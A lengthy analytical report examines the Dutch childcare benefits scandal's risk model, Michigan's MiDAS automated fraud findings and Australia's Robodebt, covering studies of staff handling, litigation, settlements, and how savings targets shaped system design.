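The 60 to 70% measures how often a case ended in a cut under the department's own rules and procedures. Like the 94% in the Australian tests, it doesn't measure how often the application was wrong, so it isn't the model's precision. Dienst Toeslagen reviewed 100 childcare files that the model had selected and in which staff had stopped the allowance. In 88 of them, the parent had not replied to a request for information, or had replied only in part. The law required staff to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before stopping payment, but they sent a reminder in only 6 of the 88 cases. Some of these parents may well have had no right to the allowance, but the department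 often stopped paying without giving them the required second chance to show that they did.

### The study of December 2024

The same study examined whether staff had treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. The researchers compared these people's files with files from other checks. For childcare allowance, they used a check known as "high benefit, high risk", which selected people simply because they received a lot of money. For rent benefit, they used the files of people whom staff had earlier marked for closer checks.

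They sorted the files by outcome and took 100 from each category: benefit stopped, cut by a large amount, cut by a smaller amount, unchanged and increased. A sixth category contained people whom the government had since recognized as victims of the scandal. They repeated this for two benefits and two ways of selecting people, which made 2,400 files. Agency staff who had never handled the model's cases went through the files and recorded what their colleagues had done, without judging whether it was right. Two outside professors, the psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, advised on the design and interpretation.

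These were the main results for childcare allowance:

| Out of 600 childcare files in each group | Selected by the model | "High benefit, high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Applicant did not reply, or not fully | 221 | 197 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Staff tried to phone the applicant or someone else involved | 96 | 77 |
| Applicant objected or asked for a review | 67 | 81 |
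| Applicant won the objection or review | 46 | 51 |
| Staff marked the person for manual checks in future | 233 | 186 |
| Staff added the person to a fraud-warning database within a year | 17 | 24 |

The agency found no sign of harsher handling. The people the model had selected did slightly better on several measures, as staff were more likely to phone them and much more likely to send them a reminder.

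The exception was the marking for future checks, which sent any new application or change to a member of staff. Staff marked 39% of the files the model had selected and 31% of the others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size. The gap was much wider where staff had stopped the allowance, at 91 out of 100 against 51. The practical effect appears to have been small, because staff asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases. Still, officials afterwards placed less trust in people the model had selected.

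The result for rent benefit is much weaker because the comparison group was unsuitable. Staff had usually checked the people in it shortly before and often did nothing further. They sent a request for information in only 12 of the 600 comparison files, compared with 423 of the files the model selected. The agency argued that the childcare comparison could serve for both benefits because staff had handled the model's rent and childcare cases in much the same way. That argument is reasonable, but a direct test would provide much stronger evidence.

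The report has other limitations. The researchers did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. They took equal numbers of files for each outcome, so they could compare how staff had reached the same result, but not whether selection by the model led to a stopped allowance more often than other checks did. They had also chosen the childcare comparison partly because its cases went through a similar process, which makes similar handling less surprising. The professors endorsed the report, but the agency's own staff had read and coded the files.

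Van Baaren and van der Heijden themselves raised the most important reservation in a note attached to the report. They wrote that staff might have been unnecessarily harsh with every group. Comparing two kinds of suspect cannot rule that out, and the inquiries' findings about the department in those years make it quite likely.

### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

Officials made the decisions, and many families' problems began before the risk model existed, contrary to the common claim that an algorithm falsely accused thousands of parents. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the first large repayment demands with serious consequences date from 2008 to 2010, at least three years before the model. The department also adopted the all-or-nothing rule in that period. The CAF cases began with suspicions about agencies, not with risk scores.

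Most victims also seem to have come under suspicion in some other way. The model selected more than 80,000 different people, and by January 2024 the government had recognized about 5,500 of them as victims. In total, it has recognized well over 20,000 victims. Officials gave the intent or gross negligence label after 3,697 of the model's selections. Even if each selection involved a different person, those people would make up only about 11 to 15% of the 25,000 to 35,000 who received the label.

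The figure of 5,500 is hard to interpret because most of the 80,000 had claimed rent benefit, while the redress scheme is for childcare allowance. Among the sampled childcare files, excluding the category made up entirely of victims, the government had recognized as victims 146 of 500 people selected by the model and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Because of how the researchers drew the sample, these figures are not estimates for all childcare claimants. But in the sample, a simple rule that selected people with large allowances led to about as many recognized victims as the learned model did.

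The model still put families at serious risk, because it selected cases for checks nearly 93,000 times while a small error could cost a family a year's allowance. The most damaging consequence was a label of intent or gross negligence, which officials gave after 3,085 of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, or about one in eight. The agency did not have the corresponding figure for the comparison group, so nobody knows whether the model's selections led to the label more often.

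A more accurate model would not have solved the problem either. The family in the example had left €200 unpaid, so flagging their claim as likely to contain an error would have been correct. The injustice was in demanding €9,000 and then treating the debt as a sign of dishonesty. Under those rules, a model that found more small errors would have ruined more families.

### What happened to the families

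Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a parent who gave evidence to the 2024 inquiry, said her payments ended without an explanation or a phone call: "Everything was stopped." When she later read her file, she found notes of staff conversations about the parents at her childcare provider. She summed up their attitude as punishing the parents, showing no mercy and setting everything to zero.

Some families spent years on the minimum income the rules left them while they repaid debts they should never have had. The most vulnerable families, with the lowest incomes and the largest debts, were often the ones officials had labeled. The authorities also placed some victims' children in care. A government letter from September 2026, published in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes measures to support these young people after a committee reported on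 what had happened to them. It is hard to determine how many of these children would have been placed in care without the debts.

The first parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By then it had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11, but the wider redress operation had just begun. About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. The government has now finished nearly all the full assessments of who was a victim, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

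The government may have recognized too many parents as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the wrongful payments, which delayed help for the real victims. The government will not ask for the money back. If NRC is right, any count of recognized victims, including the 5,500 whom the model had selected, overstates the number of families the department wronged.

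Many parents are still waiting for compensation for losses beyond the standard payment. They can go to a foundation, SGH, which calculates their losses from their account of what happened, or submit a claim through a government website. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), parents can get an offer within a month through the website, while SGH takes about three times as long, but four in five choose SGH. In September 2026 the foundation was completing around 300 claims a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, as the government has promised. That implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at the current rate. According to Moinat's parliamentary questions about the delays, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*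 (2026), parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claim.

The state may also owe more to the victims' children. In a judgment published on November 25, 2026, the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for the harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the state secretary for finance on December 3 in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

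## How did Michigan's MiDAS decide that claimants had lied?

Dutch officials often took a large debt or a missing document as a sign of dishonesty. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned a similar assumption into a rule that software could apply overnight, without anyone reviewing the case. The agency had planned from the start to automate decisions, and it invited bids for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013.

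### From a discrepancy to a finding of fraud

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, summarized the claims of people who later sued. They alleged that one of the software's tests found fraud if someone had reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they earned some. Anyone who lost a job in the middle of a quarter and then claimed benefits could fit that description without having lied.

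The agency sometimes calculated an overpayment by spreading a person's earnings evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did over fortnights. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had recommended this for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the case of Khadija Cole, who drew benefits in the spring of 2014. The agency decided that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and that it had overpaid her by $362 in each. Cole argued that these figures came from averaging, and the court agreed that there was evidence for this. A fixed salary could also produce identical weekly figures.

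When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The form invited people to add a statement and evidence, but the software based its decision on the boxes they ticked.

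MiDAS usually made these decisions at night. The word "batch" in the case files marks each step the software took by itself. Kristen Mendyk's fraud cases went from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who had reviewed her file still testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

The questionnaire was also less fair than the one it replaced. The old form gave claimants facts about the allegation and warned them that the agency would find fraud if they did not reply, but the new form did neither. CSG had advised the agency to cut some of the answers that cleared people, such as one attributing the overpayment to a mistake. It had also advised the agency to state plainly that the form was about fraud and how much money was at stake, but the agency ignored that advice. Keeping the warning would have cost almost nothing, so a shortage of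 money can't explain its removal, though carelessness might.

### Why silence proves so little

Records can show an overpayment, but not whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS inferred that from silence or a ticked box.

Silence is evidence of lying only if liars are more likely than honest people to leave the form unanswered. As a made-up example, suppose the agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 former claimants, of whom 100 have lied and 900 have not. In each group, 80% never see the form, and everyone else replies and clears their name. If the agency treats silence as fraud, it will find fraud in 800 cases, 80 involving liars and 720 involving honest people. It will be wrong in 90% of those cases, the same rate as if it had picked people at random from the 1,000, and it will also have cleared 20 liars.

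MiDAS reopened claims from as long ago as 2007, so many claimants had an ordinary reason for not seeing the form. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and, a year later, found that she had committed fraud. She had agreed to electronic messages, but argued that nothing in the email asking her to check her account suggested it was important.

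Michelle Davison had opted for paper mail and later moved. The post office returned the agency's first notice of its decision in November 2014. She phoned the agency in late December and gave her new address, but it did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days later it issued another finding of fraud. She learned of it when the federal government diverted her tax refund to the agency.

The claimants' accounts also have weaknesses. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading its letters. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), somebody checked her account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings, so she may have had more warning than she remembered. Still, failing to read a message in 2014 is poor evidence that someone lied to get benefits in 2013.

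People who did read the notices could find them confusing. MiDAS sent two with the same title and form number but different contents. One gave the reason for the overpayment, such as quitting a job voluntarily. In the other, the agency accused the claimant of deliberate deception without explaining why it thought the claimant had intended to deceive. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal if there was a good reason for the delay, which people with old addresses and unused accounts most needed to know.

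### Answers the software could not read

Some people had given the agency accurate information that MiDAS did not have. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal records and appeal decisions that point to a serious fault in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe to the new $47 million system. Government Technology carries the newspaper's 2017 article under the title *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

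MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had correctly reported that he quit his job in August 2013. At his hearing, the agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud, and in April 2014 the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Another claimant, Nathan Gazza, had faxed a form to the agency. The fax went into a separate archive of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read, so nobody processed the information. A person who replied on paper could therefore look the same in the system as one who had never replied.

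Gregory Saltzman had not registered for work, which claimants must do to receive benefits, but MiDAS did not detect this and kept paying him for months. The agency then accused him of fraud. The judge who cleared him wrote that its evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter", since nobody improves their chances of getting benefits by failing to register.

The agency would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a problem with the data. CSG's reports from 2014 suggest that the problem was substantial, since work on cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload and source documents were often missing. This is the best evidence from Michigan for the view that the scandal was due to incompetence. But lost records led to accusations only because the rules treated missing information as proof of fraud. If the agency had sent such cases to an investigator,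 the lost records would have caused long delays but far fewer false findings.

### Penalties and collection

The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts below $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. The total owed, including repayment, would therefore rise from $1,497 for a $499 overpayment to $2,500 for a $500 one. The Detroit Free Press described the fourfold penalty as the highest in the country. In Cole's case, it added $18,824 to an alleged overpayment of $4,706.

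If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS automatically sent a demand for the overpayment, the penalty and interest. It then sent requests to the state and federal governments for the person's tax refunds, and if the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. In February 2014 it billed Mendyk for about $32,700, of which $22,702 was a penalty. Over the next two and a half years it took $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages. She said she did not learn of the fraud findings until she tried to claim benefits again in 2017.

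The agency also pursued its fraud accusations in bankruptcy court. When Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole filed for bankruptcy, they listed their debts to the agency. The agency asked the court not to cancel Cahoo's debt, citing her alleged fraud, and opposed Mendyk's bankruptcy too. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. In April 2017, however, she signed an agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70. Cole had signed a similar admission two weeks earlier. These admissions may be true, but they are weak evidence of fraud. Mendyk's agreement reduced her original bill by almost four-fifths, which would have been a good reason to sign whether or not she had misreported her wages on purpose.

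### What the 93% figure covers

The agency's first review of its fraud findings, which found the 93% error rate, covered cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement. The later review covered cases in which staff had played some part. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations among the fully automated cases, which implies that it re-examined roughly 21,500 of them.

| | Decided by software alone | Some human involvement |
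|---|---|---|
| Cases in the review | About 21,500 (implied) | About 28,000 |
| Findings of fraud reversed | 93% | 47.5% of those reviewed by May 2017 |
| Wrong findings | About 20,000 | About 13,300, if that rate held |

On these figures, about 33,000 of the 53,633 findings (62%) were wrong. The two reviews leave out about 4,000 cases, and if all of those were wrong too, the total would be about 37,000 (70%). News reports often give a slightly higher number. For example, Michigan Public's *Two people falsely accused of unemployment fraud can take case* (2019) reports that the system mistakenly flagged 40,000 claims.

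The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but they didn't necessarily catch half the mistakes, because their cases may have had better evidence to begin with. Their involvement could also be slight. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires by hand in 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed his answers into it and opened the cases, and about four hours later the software closed them with four findings of fraud. Staff who made the decisions themselves had to follow the same rules as the software, which helps explain why almost half of the findings they were involved in were wrong.

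A reversal means that the agency could no longer support its accusation of fraud. Some of these claimants had probably still made mistakes and owed the overpayment, though not the penalty. By the time Michigan Public reported the 93% figure, the agency had repaid $5.4 million to people it had wrongly found guilty of fraud.

### The Zynda settlement

The United Auto Workers union, a legal center in Detroit and several accused claimants sued agency officials in federal court in Zynda v. Arwood. They wanted to stop the practice and did not ask for damages. In 2016 the court found flaws in the system, and in February 2017 Judge Robert Cleland dismissed the case after the two sides settled. According to WNMU-FM's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017), the state said the deal confirmed practices it had already adopted after it stopped automated fraud findings in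 August 2015.

Besides formalizing existing practice, the agreement required the agency to suspend all collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings it had made while using it. Davison won her late appeal in May 2017, after her case went through this review.

### Bauserman and the right to damages

Grant Bauserman sued the agency in state court in September 2015, seeking compensation for everyone whose money it had taken without a fair process. The Michigan Court of Appeals threw the case out in 2017 because he had sued more than nine months after the agency notified him of its decision, and the law gave him only six.

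In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period for suing began when the agency first took someone's property. The agency had taken Bauserman's tax refund less than three months before he sued, so his claim could proceed. Teddy Broe's claim could too, but Karl Williams's was still too late. If the period had started with the notice, people who never saw the notice could have lost their right to sue before they knew about it.

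The agency then argued that the claimants could not seek damages because they already had a right of appeal under unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied, because an appeal over benefits could not make up for seizing property without a fair process.

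Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature can create a right to damages. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an existing test that allows damages in some cases, but concluded that the test did not support damages here. The majority assumed, as courts do at this stage, that the claimants' account was true, so its ruling did not establish how MiDAS had treated them.

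The State of Michigan (2022) announced the $20 million settlement three months later. About 3,200 people shared it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan that everyone would receive more than they had lost, with substantial extra compensation for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

The settlement reached only about a tenth of the roughly 33,000 people implied by the agency's reviews. According to Michigan Public (2022), it excluded people whose money the agency had first taken before a certain date, which is consistent with the six-month limit. Others left out may never have lost any money. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the judge said "there's nothing I can do to change what has happened in the past" when rejecting one objection to the deal.

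### Were officials or contractors liable?

Cahoo and four other claimants sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors in federal court in 2017. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed them to pursue a claim that the agency had taken their property without a fair process. The district court refused to certify the case as a class action, so they could not sue on behalf of everyone affected. It also dismissed Pak's claim and removed most of the officials from the case.

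That left two supervisors, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court gave them qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The claimants had originally alleged that the agency cut off benefits without a hearing, which the courts had long forbidden. But the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants were no longer receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices and offering an appeal, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. One of the three judges dissented in part.

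The Michigan and federal courts both concluded that claimants lost their property only when the agency took it. This helped claimants in the Bauserman case, because it meant two of them had sued in time, but it helped the officials' defense in the Cahoo case, because the agency had sent its notices before taking anything.

The contractors' responsibility was harder to judge. FAST Enterprises set up almost every part of MiDAS, but the agency supplied the rules for finding fraud. CSG managed the project and had no authority to set the rules, but it recommended averaging and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, although it had helped draft the bidding document that asked for full automation.

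Both companies argued that the agency was to blame. In March 2021 the district court refused to dismiss the claims against them, because a jury could conclude that they had contributed to the harm and should have foreseen it. The court did not accept FAST's argument that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Michigan law already required the agency to have its representatives examine claims, and FAST had promised that its system would comply with state and federal law. The companies' employees used state email addresses and worked in teams with agency staff, and in January 2022 the court confirmed that private companies working this closely with the state could be liable for violating constitutional rights.

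Within months of the 2023 ruling, the four claimants settled for $180,000 before the case reached a jury, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies maintained that they would have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers added that the claimants had conceded FAST was not responsible for any of the harm. The settlement left open whether a company that builds unlawful rules into software must pay for the consequences.

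### Has Michigan replaced MiDAS?

Michigan kept using MiDAS after August 2015, but required staff to verify every finding of fraud. In November 2022 the agency awarded a $78 million contract for a new system to Deloitte, the consultancy that had helped develop the Dutch risk model. Julia Dale, then the agency's director, told Bridge Michigan that she expected the contract to be final in 2023 and that the system would then take two years to put into operation.

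That schedule pointed to a launch in 2025. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), published that May, still described the agency's modernization as under way. It is unclear whether the new system had fully replaced MiDAS by late 2026. A Michigan law passed after the scandal forbids the agency, whichever system it uses, to find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy.

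## How did fear of being cheated shape what the systems were built to achieve?

If fear of being cheated explains these scandals, four things should be true in each country:

1. Leaders talked about cheats far more than the measured level of fraud justified.
2. Their suspicion became a target, in money or in numbers of cases.
3. Officials designed the system to meet that target.
4. Nobody counted the harm to innocent people.

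The evidence supports all four fairly well for Australia. It is more mixed for the Netherlands, where the harshest rule came before the targets, and for Michigan, where the state also wanted to replace an old computer system.

### Was there much fraud to fear?

In January 2015 Scott Morrison, Australia's new Minister for Social Services, told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The next month he approved further work on the proposal that became Robodebt. Catherine Holmes later wrote that the evidence before her royal commission showed welfare fraud to be "miniscule", but that ministers had given a very different impression over the years. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her preface, in which she blames politicians on both sides for this rhetoric. She gives no fraud rate there, so "miniscule" is her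 judgment of the evidence.

The government also presented Robodebt as part of a fight against fraud. Its 2015 budget packaged the scheme with Taskforce Integrity, which brought in federal police officers to crack down on welfare fraud. The royal commission noted that people often mentioned the two together, and that this was no coincidence. Presenting them together put people whose payslips didn't match a tax record in the same political category as criminals.

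The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that Michigan overpaid 7.21% of its unemployment benefits in 2009, or $267.9 million, but that only 0.74% of benefits, or $27.6 million, were lost to fraud. The national fraud rate was 2.05%, though states define fraud differently. Michigan Legislature's *UIA Special Fraud Control Fund* (2011), an analysis by legislative staff, gave legislators all these figures before they voted on a new anti-fraud law.

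According to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), a representative of the Michigan Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, testified that $143 million had gone to people who were working while fraudulently claiming benefits, about five times the official estimate for all fraud. It's hard to see where that figure came from, since the representative also said such cases made up 30% of overpayments, which would have been about $80 million.

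Michigan had good reason to worry about its money. Pluta's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* reported that the state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to keep paying benefits during the recession, and that auditors estimated overpayments and undetected fraud had cost $260 million. The agency disputed some of the auditors' findings of fraud. A low fraud rate in one year also doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next. After March 2020, the state overpaid more than $6 billion on claims that it should have flagged as potentially fraudulent, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). Within ten years, Michigan's agency had been both too suspicious of claimants and too trusting.

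Legislators worried more about some losses than others, however. While debating the 2011 law, the state Senate rejected an amendment that would have also aimed the anti-fraud measures at employers' underpaid unemployment taxes. The vote was 24 to 13, with only one Republican in favor, according to MichiganVotes' *2011 House Bill 4408* (2011). Employers who lied could still be penalized, but senators who cared only about the missing money would have had little reason to leave employers out of the new measures.

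In the Netherlands, the fear was based on a real crime. In April 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians into the country to register at an address, claim rent and healthcare benefits in advance, and go home. The fraud amounted to a few million euros, which was small for a national benefits system, and had nothing to do with childcare. Even so, it caused a political panic, and the department launched its risk model that same month.

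The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry of 2024 concluded that politicians and journalists had brought out the worst in each other. Journalists wrote about social security fraud disproportionately often, mostly when the suspects had a migration background, and members of parliament pressed ministers to be tougher. The inquiry's evidence on the true level of fraud is weaker than Michigan's. The best evidence comes from four teams that the benefits department set up with anti-fraud money. They found very few cases, and although they may have missed some, they had every reason to look hard.

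### How did suspicion become a target?

The Australian government expected its 2015 package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Department of Human Services planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 per discrepancy.

That estimate made sense only if a discrepancy usually meant a debt, which the royal commission disputed. The government added two financial years to the plan in its next mid-year budget update and another three a year later. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot by the time the online system went fully live in September 2016.

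Dutch politicians also counted on savings before they knew where the money would come from. The parties that formed a government in 2010 agreed on a tougher fraud policy for social security and budgeted for €180 million in savings from it. The figure was based on mistaken assumptions by the government's economic forecasters. The savings proved hard to achieve, but ministers kept the target despite several warnings.

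The childcare and rent benefits got their own target in the summer of 2013, a few months after the Bulgarian affair. The finance ministry's budget inspectorate asked the benefits department whether it could raise more money by fighting fraud. According to the minutes of a management meeting that July, the cabinet was still looking for money, and one manager wanted to deal quickly with examples of anti-fraud work that brought in a lot of money.

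The result was a "business case", an agreement under which extra checks had to pay for themselves. The department got €25 million a year and used it to hire about 100 people for the four new teams. Another €8 million went to the Interior Ministry, for things such as the population register. The money came in equal parts from the childcare and rent benefit budgets, and the ministries responsible expected to get at least as much back in benefits the department did not pay out. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department, told the first parliamentary inquiry that the ministries really wanted to see that money again.

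Michigan had a fund that grew with the number of penalties, though it seems to have had no such annual target. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Revisions* (2012), the 2011 law put penalties and interest from claimants into a Special Fraud Control Fund that only the unemployment agency could use. The agency had to spend the money first on software with a proven record of detecting and collecting overpayments, then on the running costs of finding more. It had five months to get the first software working. In an earlier analysis, legislative staff predicted that better detection would probably bring in more penalties, which could then pay for more detection.

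Fear of fraud was only one of the reasons for buying MiDAS. According to Metro Times, the contract with FAST Enterprises listed its goals as better customer service, less manual work, more accurate data and lower costs. It included detecting fraud "where possible" as one way to lower costs. Fear explains the agency's other purchases better. The agency spent $2 million on temporary software to detect and recover overpayments, and awarded SAS a $14 million contract for fraud-detection software that was to become part of MiDAS.

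### Where did Michigan's penalty money go?

In *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a briefing for the Michigan House of Representatives, Gielczyk (2019) tracked the account that received penalties and interest from claimants and from employers who had not paid their contributions on time.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Money received | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010-11 | $16.7 million | $3.1 million |
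| 2012-13 | $26.7 million | $35.1 million |
| 2013-14 | $29.4 million | $63.5 million |
| 2014-15 | $47.7 million | $110.0 million |
| 2015-16 | $61.0 million | $159.5 million |
| 2016-17 | $31.2 million | $159.9 million |
| 2017-18 | $44.5 million | $160.1 million |

MiDAS opened to claimants at the start of the 2013-14 fiscal year, and the account's income doubled over the next two years. But that income had already been rising, and nobody knows how much of it came from people the agency had falsely accused.

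A later refund gives a rough idea of how much of the account's extra income was wrongly taken. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which then oversaw unemployment insurance, announced that it was returning more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. From 2013-14 to 2015-16, the account received $138 million, about $58 million more than if its income had stayed at the 2012-13 level. Even if the whole refund had consisted of penalties and interest, it would explain only a little over a third of that increase. This estimate assumes that the agency refunded most of what it had wrongly taken, which is uncertain.

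Until 2015 the state could spend the money only on running the unemployment agency, which had federal funds for most of its costs and used very little of the money. Legislators then allowed the state to spend it on job training as well. In 2016-17, $25.9 million went to a training program for skilled trades and $10 million went directly into the state's general budget. The following year, the account paid for $14.5 million in spending on jobs and training that the general budget used to cover.

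Michigan began using money from fraud penalties to pay for other things around the time the agency stopped automated fraud findings, so these uses can't have been the reason for MiDAS's design. They did give the state a reason to keep collecting penalties afterwards.

### How did the targets affect the design?

At the old pace of about 20,000 files a year, Australian officers would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 discrepancies. The savings therefore depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, designers who had taken advice on human behavior left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

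The scheme also left claimants to find their old payslips, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Asking employers, as officers used to do, would have taken staff time and reduced the savings.

None of this required an order from the minister. On February 20, 2015, Morrison agreed in writing that officials should work on the policy and legislative changes the proposal needed. Less than two weeks later, a draft of the budget proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Morrison had not asked officials to avoid legislation and had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

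That finding fits pressure to meet a savings target better than it fits a minister telling his staff to break the law. A new law would have had to change people's entitlements for past years, which the royal commission thought would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Leaving out the legislation let officials keep both their savings figure and their place in the May budget. The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined the conduct of the public servants involved, described many of them as experienced, with excellent reputations, and focused on one objective, "delivering savings by reducing fraud in the welfare system".

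The Dutch target had its clearest effect in 2018. The four teams had found little fraud but still had to earn back their costs, so they looked for errors instead, mainly in applications the risk model had selected. In September it became clear that the department would miss its €25 million target. Managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on "high benefit, high risk" files, which covered people who received more than €20,000 and who by definition had low incomes.

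Monique van de Bospoort, the manager in charge of the teams, explained the choice to the Dutch House of Representatives inquiry by saying that any group of files contains some unjustified claims, and the ones in this group were worth more. The all-or-nothing rule raised their value further. If the department had corrected only the actual overpayment, at €180 per case as in the example of the lower-income family, it would have needed almost 139,000 cases to reach €25 million, compared with 1,250 if it set allowances of €20,000 to zero.

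To carry out half of the extra checks, managers moved staff from the team that handled objections. That December the department postponed its answers to 1,950 objections by six weeks. This also helped the 2018 figures, because any repayment it had to reverse would now count against the following year. According to Van de Bospoort, the managers were not enthusiastic about this. They had wanted to get rid of the target for some time, but thought that meeting it first would make the ministries more willing to listen.

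However, the department had adopted the all-or-nothing rule out of suspicion four years before the business case. The target made the rule more profitable but can't explain why the department adopted it.

In Michigan, the pressure came from legislators. The agency had laid off 450 people, about a third of its staff, because of budget cuts, according to *Employers*, an article from the Small Business Association of Michigan. Its director, Steve Arwood, then told staff not to attend fraud hearings unless at least $15,000 was at stake. This infuriated a Senate committee, because the legislature had just lowered the felony threshold for unemployment fraud from $25,000 to $3,500. Senator Jack Brandenburg accused Arwood of changing the law's intent. Arwood replied that the layoffs had left him no choice, but admitted the decision was a bad one, and a new directive followed within days.

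So the agency was supposed to pursue many more small cases with two-thirds of its staff, which it could hardly do without automation. Michigan Public (2015) reported that in 2014, the first full year of MiDAS, the agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the usual number. The caseload and staffing explain why nobody had time to find out why people hadn't replied, but not why the rules treated a failure to reply as a lie.

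### What happens when finding money becomes the goal?

Engineers call it objective misspecification when a system optimizes a measured target instead of the goal its owners intended. A welfare agency is meant to pay everyone the right amount. That is hard to measure because someone has to recheck claims one by one, while the money an agency recovers is easy to add up. If the agency's budget or reputation depends on the amount recovered, its staff and software will work to increase that amount even when doing so conflicts with paying people correctly.

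| What happens | Are people paid more correctly? | Does the agency get closer to its target? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency recovers a real overpayment | Yes | Yes |
| Better data stop claimants from making a mistake | Yes | No |
| The agency repays someone it has underpaid | Yes | No |
| An officer spends a day clearing an innocent person | Yes | No |
| An innocent person pays a false debt | No | Yes |

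The target matches the goal only in the top row, the case politicians had in mind. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate part of paying people correctly, but it was a mistake to reward only that part.

Better data also made it harder for the UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, to meet its financial target. Its business case had an expected net return of €43 million, and the agency counted recovered benefits as income. Then a new system began to pass on changes in people's wages automatically, so claimants could in principle no longer commit fraud by misreporting them. That left the agency with less money to recover. Hans van der Vlist, who headed the tax authority's criminal investigators, called it a completely perverse incentive that an organization loses money by improving its supervision.

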